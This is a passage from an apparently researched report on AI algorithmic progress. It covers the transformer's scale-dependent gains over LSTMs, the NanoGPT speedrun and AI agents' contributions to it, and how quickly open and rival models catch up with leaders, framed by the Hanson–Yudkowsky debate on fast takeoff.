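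During training the whole text is known in advance, so the computer can make these comparisons for all the words at once. It does this by multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very quickly. The disadvantage is the number of comparisons, since a thousand words make about half a million pairs and ten thousand words make about fifty million. A trained transformer still writes its answers one word at a time.

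### Removing one innovation at a time

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. They trained a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

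| Newer choice | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescale the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Adjust the network with a procedure called AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Encode the positions of words as rotations instead of fixed waves | 1.44 times |
| Use a newer formula for how strongly each unit responds | 1.17 times |
| Use a simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 times |
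| Follow a better timetable for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 times |

None of these changes alone halved the compute. Multiplying the gains for everything in the table except AdamW gives a factor of about 3.5, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed those changes together, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the old engine, and one would then overestimate how much the new engine had improved the car. Wu's factors for KataGo could be too high for the same reason.

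The modern transformer as a whole needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Some innovations are hard to test on small networks, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network works on each word), 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into units. Multiplied together, these four gains come to about 76, so the innovations the researchers could identify fall short of the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

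### Two curves with different slopes

The missing gain might exist only on larger computers. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and 2017-style transformers at many sizes. They found that each design's error, meaning how badly it predicts the next word, followed a curve of the form

error = 1.9 + *A* ÷ *C*^α

where *C* is the compute used for training. The 1.9 is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows.

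| Design | *A* | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a modern transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, even though their exponents look similar. The two kinds of transformer have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 are worth about the same at any scale.

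The curves also show how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. With 10¹⁸ operations, the modern transformer has an avoidable error of 86.2 ÷ (10¹⁸)^0.093, or about 1.83. An LSTM reaches 1.83 when *C* = (39.7 ÷ 1.83)^(1/0.067), which is about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 90 times as many. Repeating the calculation at other scales gives:

| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same error | Gain from the transformer |
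|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90 times |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540 times |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 times |

The transformer's gain over the LSTM is scale-dependent. It grows sixfold with every hundredfold increase in compute, although neither design has changed. A survey that compared each year's best transformer with an LSTM would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything since 2017.

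Measured progress therefore also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Effective compute doesn't capture this difference because it treats algorithmic progress as a single number. *GATE* lists this among its model's limitations.

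### How to spend a compute budget

The other scale-dependent gain in the study came from a better rule for using compute, not from an architecture. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. A developer with ten times the compute who followed their rule would make the network 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that size and text should grow equally, so that each would be about 3.2 times as large.

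Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that the newer rule saves. The gain is 1.07 times at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.2 times at 10²⁰, but 3.4 times at 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. Kaplan's mistake came partly from studying networks that were too small. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until Chinchilla, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

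Putting everything together for the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 10²² operations, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Later improvements and mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

(The 352 is much lower than the 3,200 in the earlier table mostly because it refers to an early transformer with a poor balance of model size and training text.) The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations that the study missed could explain the remaining gap.

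### How far the curves can be trusted

All the experiments ran on eight graphics cards in three days. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Over that range, a small error in a slope greatly changes the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Commentators quoted gains of over 20,000 times from an earlier version of the study. The two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the progress in every variant.

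The comparison may be biased toward transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to train them well and few have studied how to scale up LSTMs. Researchers also used to think plain gradient descent was much worse than newer procedures for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by finding better settings. Similar work might improve LSTMs. On the other hand, the study puts the gain from the transformer at 77 times for the compute of 2017, which is close to the 60 times that Ho and colleagues had found by a different method.

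The measurements also omit part of the transformer's advantage. They count operations, not time, so they leave out the time a transformer can save by using thousands of processors at once.

Mixture of experts may also have contributed more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They treated it as doubling efficiency at any scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² operations in one and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ in the other. If either is right, scale-dependent changes provided an even larger share of the total.

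### Better data

Several researchers think most recent "algorithmic" progress is really progress in training data. Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he adds that changes to architectures and training procedures have begun to matter more since 2024.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took a published transformer recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. The oldest collection held web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest held text selected by a program trained to pick out text that improves a model. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, better text made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

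This supports the finding that later changes to the transformer's design saved little compute. It doesn't contradict the finding that the transformer itself mattered most, because every recipe in the test was already a transformer. Patel and Han warn that compute savings understate the value of the later changes, since many keep very large networks from breaking down during training. Without them, a developer might be unable to use a big computer at all.

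Data quality may also matter less for larger models. A small network has limited capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt once there was enough compute.

Progress in data fits Hanson's picture better than the transformer does, because it comes from many separate efforts to collect and filter text. But a company can keep its data secret more easily than the general idea of an architecture. Much of the work also consists of trying a filter and seeing whether the model improves, and Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could run such tests.

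### How fast is software improving each year?

Byrnes lists three estimates that nearly agree in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months. A guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, implies 6 months, and a study of the falling price of using open models implies about 7½. A wider selection shows much less agreement:

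| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Public recipes and data together, on small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Identified innovations compared with an LSTM, with growing compute |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Published language models, 2012 to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (2 to 50) | Performance on many tests, including some effects of later training |
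| Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 16 times (median) | Compute that later models need to match earlier ones |

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reports the last three figures for Epoch AI. His own best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, though he acknowledges that his estimate is somewhat arbitrary.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of training. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its estimate describes past progress better than current progress, because developers have since put a lot of effort into later stages, such as training a model to reason before it answers. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. The higher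 estimates include some of the gains from these later stages.

They also depend on different assumptions. Ho assumed in his 2024 model that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. With a correction by the economist Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Patel and Han avoid that problem by running their own experiments, but their models are too small to show most of the gains that depend on scale.

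Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. He chooses a level of ability, finds the models that reached it, and measures how much less compute the later ones used. There are few suitable models, so an unusual pair can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

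A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model to imitate an existing one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability and needed 3 percent of the compute, not counting the teacher's own training. Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the high estimates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

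In Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky, the rate of catch-up progress is mainly useful for estimating how far rivals lag behind the leader. At 16 times a year, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in a year, while at 3 times a year it would need a third of the leader's compute. But the leading project has no better model to learn from, so Scher's rate is a poor guide to how fast it could extend its lead.

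Ho also doubts that new designs alone could explain his rate of 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and at that rate efficiency should have grown about a millionfold between them. Yet both are transformers, and their designs look fairly similar. He thinks most of the gain came from better data and scale-dependent improvements, though he isn't sure the numbers add up.

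### Whose side does the transformer take?

The transformer is strong evidence against Hanson's view of architecture. LSTMs were a reasonable choice, yet replacing them with the transformer provided almost three quarters of the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The small improvements that Hanson expects to dominate provided about an eighth.

He does better on hardware. The compute in training runs grew about 10 million times over roughly the same period. Measured in doublings, that growth accounts for about two thirds of the total progress, and the two scale-dependent changes account for another 30 percent. Only about 4 percent came from improvements that would have helped equally on a small computer. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress in the study comes to a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would provide in ten years.

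The transformer probably also caused part of the growth in hardware, because it made very large purchases of compute worthwhile. A company that had to buy 31,000 times as much compute to halve the avoidable error might never have built today's data centres.

The transformer also weakens Hanson's argument from the smooth progress of technologies such as locomotives. The transformer was one large innovation, but its benefits arrived gradually, as people bought more chips. Smooth progress therefore doesn't rule out large innovations. But an innovation of this kind doesn't by itself produce a fast takeoff, because its owner has to wait for the hardware.

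The exception is a hardware overhang of the kind Yudkowsky and Byrnes have in mind. In the worked example, a world that had kept using LSTMs until it had enough hardware for 10²² operations would have gained a factor of 3,200 as soon as someone trained a good transformer. If there is an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, it could bring a very large gain on the computers of 2026.

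Forethought suggests that such a discovery may not stay unnoticed for long, because a better design becomes easier to recognise as compute grows. Even a badly built transformer would now be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would need little skill to see that it was better. This also makes secrecy less useful, since rivals with large computers would probably make the same discovery.

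Google published the transformer design, and OpenAI was using it within about a year. If Google had kept it secret, its advantage at the compute of 2017 would have been a factor of 77. Compute in notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so a rival that relied on more hardware alone would have needed about three years to make up that difference, and Google could have bought more hardware in that time too. A secret transformer might therefore have given Google a long lead, provided that nobody else had the same idea.

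Scale-dependent gains also change what we can infer about an explosion in software while hardware is held constant. Forethought reports that the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study found a gain of 21,400 times with growing compute, but only 155 times with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. That is about half as many doublings, and most of them still came from the transformer. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, because past research seems to have achieved less without more compute. Forethought thinks the evidence could point either way. If each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithm useful, researchers with future computers may have far more to discover than past progress suggests.

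### Could someone have invented it earlier?

Someone else might soon have invented the transformer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has a half-finished essay on how one could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers knew before 2017 that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across longer texts. *You Could’ve Invented Transformers* similarly proposes a tutorial that would derive the design step by step from simple models based on short sequences of words, because the finished design can seem to have "dropped out of the sky".

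Patel thinks the example shows what automated research could do. AI systems already solve hard mathematical problems by persistently trying things and connecting ideas from different fields. He argues that this is even more valuable in AI research, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe works, whereas mathematicians want new concepts and theories, and there is little evidence so far that AI systems can produce profound ones. If the most important architecture of the decade combined known ideas, an AI system that tries such combinations might find the next one.

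The claim relies on hindsight, because retracing a path to the transformer is much easier than choosing it from all the other combinations that looked promising in 2015. A first attempt with poor settings might also have lost to a well-tuned LSTM. Still, experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a search could have identified the transformer's advantage with little compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, a well-tuned transformer was about 15 times as efficient as an LSTM, a far larger gain than they found from any of the small changes they tested. By contrast, the better balance between model size and amount of training text makes almost no difference at 10¹⁸ operations, so an automated search on small computers would probably have missed it.

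If a new architecture can come from combining published ideas, every company with a capable AI can search the same literature for it, so the search would not necessarily favour one project. The company with the most compute would still have an advantage, since it could try more combinations and test them at a scale where the best ones stand out.

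## The NanoGPT speedrun: progress in 82 steps

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The task and the hardware stay the same, and contestants publish the program behind every new record, so one can see how lumpy the progress was. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 82 seconds, a 33-fold gain. All of it came from software, mostly through small steps that used other people's ideas.

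*Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), by Keller Jordan, who started the contest, gives the rules and early results. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a transformer with 124 million adjustable numbers, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model of 2019, until its average error on unseen web text falls to 3.28. That error is equivalent to choosing the next piece of text from about 27 equally likely options (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Contestants may change the architecture, the training procedure and the code, but not the text. They must also repeat the run often enough to show that the result wasn't luck.

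### A few large steps and many small ones

The 82 records include the 45-minute program by Karpathy and others that everyone started from, so there were 81 improvements. On average, each made training 4.4 percent faster, since 1.044⁸¹ is about 33. But the steps were far from equal. Counted in doublings, the five largest account for 46 percent of the progress:

| Record | Main change | Minutes before and after | Share of doublings |
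|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (October 2024) | Four changes to the network's design and starting values | 22.3 → 15.2 | 11% |
| 2 (June 2024) | Better size of adjustments; word positions encoded as rotations | 45 → 31.4 | 10% |
| 12 (November 2024) | A new software library for attention | 7.2 → 5.0 | 10% |
| 9 (November 2024) | Extra shortcuts through the network, and smaller changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 8% |
| 3 (October 2024) | The Muon optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 | 7% |

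Muon is the only one of the five whose central idea came from the contest. It is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers during training. An ordinary adjustment to a table of these numbers can be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon would make all three roughly 1, so the weak directions count too. According to Jordan, the network then needs about a third less text, and Muon's extra calculations add under 2 percent to the running time. Including further work on it in records 4 and 6, Muon accounts for 14 percent of the doublings. But a key part of its calculation came from outside research, in a draft paper that the researcher Jeremy Bernstein had sent to Jordan's team.

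METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records in April 2026 with the help of an AI model. Together these records made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a new library or adapting a known method, contributed a factor of 21, or 89 percent of the speedup when measured in doublings. Ideas that contestants imported from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted a factor of 3.0, and their own inventions a factor of 1.6.

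The steps got smaller once the contestants had caught up with published research. In a second study, from July 2026, METR found that no step after mid-January 2025 gained more than 8 percent. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account, lists 16 changes from the second half of 2025 that each saved between half a second and four seconds. One of them changed the number of certain settings from 64 to 56 or 72, which made the program faster, though the writer isn't sure why.

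This is close to Hanson's picture of innovation, except that only 38 people contributed, and ten of them account for 90 percent of the speed-up. Jordan's name is on every record from the second to the tenth, which together make up half of the doublings. One contributor, who wrote the 2025 account, found most of those 16 changes, although he doesn't work in AI and had studied language models for only six months in his free time. So we can't assume that the rest of the world will find more small improvements than one team, at least on a narrow task. But the team would still need the world's published research, which supplied more than half of the doublings here.

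### What a one-percent gain costs

METR interviewed two of the most active contestants about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours of work and gained 9.8 percent in total. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and concluded that a one-percent gain takes very roughly 16 hours. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. For one record, a contestant spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and one of them worked.

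A 33-fold gain is about 350 successive gains of one percent, because 1.01³⁵¹ ≈ 33. At 16 hours each, the whole contest would have taken 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR's own estimate is only 1,650 hours, because the early gains were much cheaper:

| Period | Share of doublings | Approximate work | Work per one-percent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to record 19 (January 2025) | 76% | 330 hours | Just over 1 hour |
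| After record 19 | 24% | 1,300 hours | 16 hours |

The early contestants mostly borrowed ideas, and the estimate leaves out the work of the people who first had them. It also leaves out much of the contestants' own thinking. One of the two contestants METR interviewed said he spent around 500 hours on it over the year, which would add 30 percent to the total.

After January 2025 the cost of a one-percent gain stayed about the same, even though training time more than halved. This is surprising, since one would expect the remaining improvements to be harder to find. METR uses a standard formula from the economics of research:

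growth rate of efficiency = *R* × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency reached so far and *R* is proportional to the research effort. If β were 1, each doubling of efficiency would double the effort needed for the next one-percent gain. In the speedrun β seems to be close to zero, so steady effort produces exponential progress. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The data are also poor. The AI model estimated about seven hours for a record that had taken its maker 40.

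### What AI agents have added

In 2025 AI agents could not even reproduce most of these improvements. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the program behind each of 19 records and asked them to match the next record. They scored each agent by the time it saved, as a percentage of the time people had saved. Without hints, none of the four models tested averaged more than 20 percent. With hints, the best result was 46 percent, from an agent given three descriptions of the human solution. When this agent had to build on its own earlier programs, it recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, 20 percent of the second and none of the third.

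By early 2026, four official records credited both an AI agent and a human. METR classed all four as shallow or moderate, but a random sample of recent human records would have looked much the same. One agent discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, a mistake people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came before these successes, or how much the human partners helped.

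In its July study, METR measured the agents' costs as well. It started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000, including chips, over five days. Two older models found no speedup that held up under repeated timing. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. At METR's rate of $2,500 per one-percent gain, $10,000 of human work would have bought 4 percent. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

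The agents still achieved more than people on small budgets. METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people begin to achieve more for the same money. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. The horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if people need $10,000 for each one-percent gain, and both fall below $200 if people need $1,000.

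The AI company Prime Intellect reports more impressive results on a different version of the contest. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and they try to reach the target error in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes how two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. One of them, using Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry.

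However, the agents could read other contestants' records and open proposals, and they built heavily on them. One of the main parts of the winning program came from a proposal that the Claude agent found only after a restart. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, they made no improvement. The company's staff also intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check on progress.

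Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models from the company's August experiment, in which the models had no internet access. The runs started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best claimed human result was by then 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, which covered 82 percent of that gap. Claude Opus 5 covered 54 percent and Opus 4.8 covered 39 percent. GPT-5.5 covered only 8 percent, but its best run lasted little more than a day. The scores are also noisy, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

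So the strongest agents did not need to look at other people's entries. They may still have remembered relevant papers from their training, and Prime Intellect says that none of them produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the best ones were better experimenters. They repeated tests with borderline results, removed changes that no longer helped, and returned to ideas that had failed in an earlier version of the program. Fable 5 even tried pairs of changes that made results worse individually but helped together.

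The objection that agents mostly copy is correct, but it also applies to people, since imported and adapted ideas provided about 86 percent of the doublings in METR's sample. Copying is a bigger problem for a project trying to pull far ahead of everyone else, because it will eventually run out of other people's ideas.

### From a small model to large ones

Some of these improvements will not help with large models. Jordan expects this of changes that impose extra structure on the network. In October 2024 he applied the contest's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size, and matched an older program's performance for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. The same methods had made the small model at least 3.4 times as fast to train, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because he judged the larger model by a different test. Muon has since proved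 useful in the far larger Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The contest can also miss important improvements. Contestants can't use better training text, and they have no reason to look for gains that grow with scale. They also started with a transformer, so the largest architectural change of the period was already in place. The records contain only ideas that worked, so they make the search look more orderly than it was.

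At the contest's later pace, efficiency doubles about once a year. METR cites two analyses of models of this size from 2019 on, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, which find that efficiency grows 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. These rates are at the lower end of estimates for language models in general, as one would expect if the contest misses gains that appear only at scale.

### What thousands of agents could do

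In theory, a thousand agents as productive as the human contestants could do METR's 1,650 hours of work in less than two hours. In practice, they could not improve the program that fast, because many improvements build on earlier ones and have to be tested together. But a project with such agents would not need outsiders for small improvements, so Hanson's argument would be much weaker.

The agents of 2026 fall short of this, and more copies would only partly make up for it. If one agent can find 1.5 percent and then gets stuck, a thousand copies may mostly find the same 1.5 percent. METR compares this to apple pickers of the same height, who all soon run out of fruit because they can reach only the lower branches. Better models can find improvements that weaker ones miss, and Prime Intellect's results suggest that this ability is growing quickly, so a project might get a new batch of improvements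 with each generation of its models.

Testing would also cost far more outside the contest. A full speedrun takes less than two minutes on eight chips, and the two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR notes that developers of the largest language models may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can tell whether a new method works. Compute could therefore be the bottleneck for those models, in which case thousands of agents would have to wait for chips.

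An open contest can't show how long a company could keep its discoveries secret, but METR's figures give a rough idea of how much secrecy would help. If one team had made all of the contest's inventions, kept them secret, and used the same public ideas as everyone else, it would have ended up 1.6 times as efficient as its rivals. That is a lead of about eight months at the contest's later pace. To get much further ahead, the team would need agents that are better at inventing than any METR or Prime Intellect tested.

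## DeepSeek and open models: how long a software lead lasts

A local explosion requires a lead that rivals cannot soon copy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a roughly comparable model. DeepSeek described how it had made R1 and let anyone download it. OpenAI's secret had lasted about four months. Later measurements of how far followers lag behind leaders mostly fall between three and seven months. Whether a lead of that length matters depends on how fast the leader is improving.

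### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model that it had released on 26 December 2024. V3 is a transformer with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces. Training takes about six operations per parameter used and per piece of text, so the compute was

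6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a sixth of the compute that GPT-4 used 21 months earlier, and it scores higher on general tests. This implies that efficiency grew by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Although V3 surprised many people, that rate is close to the factor of 3 a year that Ho and colleagues had found for language models in general.

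| Idea | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | Splits much of the network into hundreds of parts and uses a few at a time | DeepSeek's refinement of mixture of experts, an old idea |
| Latent attention | Compresses the keys and values that attention has to store, which saves memory | New in DeepSeek's previous model, V2 (May 2024) |
| Balancing without a penalty | Keeps all the experts busy by adjusting how likely the network is to choose each one | New, from DeepSeek in 2024 |
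| 8-bit arithmetic | Uses less precise numbers, which chips process faster | Known method, which DeepSeek made work on a very large model |
| Predicting further ahead | Trains the network on more than just the next piece of text | Adapted from research at Meta |
| Comparing answers within a group (R1) | Simplifies training by trial and error | DeepSeek's refinement of an older OpenAI method |

In an example of the last idea, the model answers the same maths problem 16 times, and a program gives each answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.7 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. The group average replaces the second network that the older method needed to estimate how well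 the model should be doing. In one experiment DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a mathematics competition still rose from 16 to 71 percent.

DeepSeek's best-known figure is the $5.6 million cost of training V3, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this left out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the extra training for R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The omitted costs probably exceed the published figure. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research showing that AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments and producing data rather than final training runs. A rival who reads DeepSeek's papers can skip many of those experiments, so copying a method can cost far less than finding it.

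In a one-line summary, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 "at 30x lower cost". Much of that difference is in price, since DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60. Prices include profit, so they are a poor guide to how much more efficient DeepSeek's software was.

### How soon others used the ideas

Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced its trial-and-error training on a small model that played an arithmetic game. In July 2025, less than seven months after V3, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2, which has latent attention and closely follows V3's overall design. DeepSeek's later idea of sparse attention, which limits the model's attention to the most relevant parts of a long text, spread a little faster. DeepSeek introduced it in September 2025, and Z.ai's GLM-5 was using it by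 February 2026, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes.

DeepSeek's lead among open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) was also short. By late July 2025, an Alibaba model had scored higher than even the updated version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May. DeepSeek had published its methods, so this is weak evidence of how long its lead could have lasted if it had kept them secret.

### How far behind the followers are

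The most systematic estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if there is even a small chance that it is better. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has advanced by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap equals about 6.4 months of progress, close to the stricter figure. Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps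 because their makers tune them to the public ones, and because companies don't always release their best models.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a study based on unusual programming tasks, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

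Cyberattack skills are a useful check because governments test them independently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

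That narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would match them. The Decoder reports that when the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. By October Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

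The latest general figures differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, and notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on one index while the leading American model scored 65. Both could be right, because if the leading models have just improved sharply, a model only three months behind can be much less capable.

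### Behind in chips or behind in ideas?

These lags are between finished models, so they reflect both worse software and fewer chips. The software lag alone could be much shorter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Epoch AI estimates that it used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. AISI found that, on problems that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Some of that difference is profit, but it hardly suggests that the followers' software is inefficient.

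Test scores can also understate how far a follower is behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, the practical lag in early 2025 was longer than four months and has since shrunk.

### How long a model stays on top

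Hanson's argument concerns everyone else, including other leading companies that keep their models closed. Their lag is much shorter. GPT-4 was the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

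But this count tracks models, and a company's new model can replace its own old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row, from September 2024 to March 2025. It led again for at least 119 days from June 2025, with o3-pro and then GPT-5. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be sure of. So a company's lead can last about half a year, although a typical model's lasts less than two months. No company since GPT-4 has come close to a lead that would shut out its rivals.

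### How ideas get out

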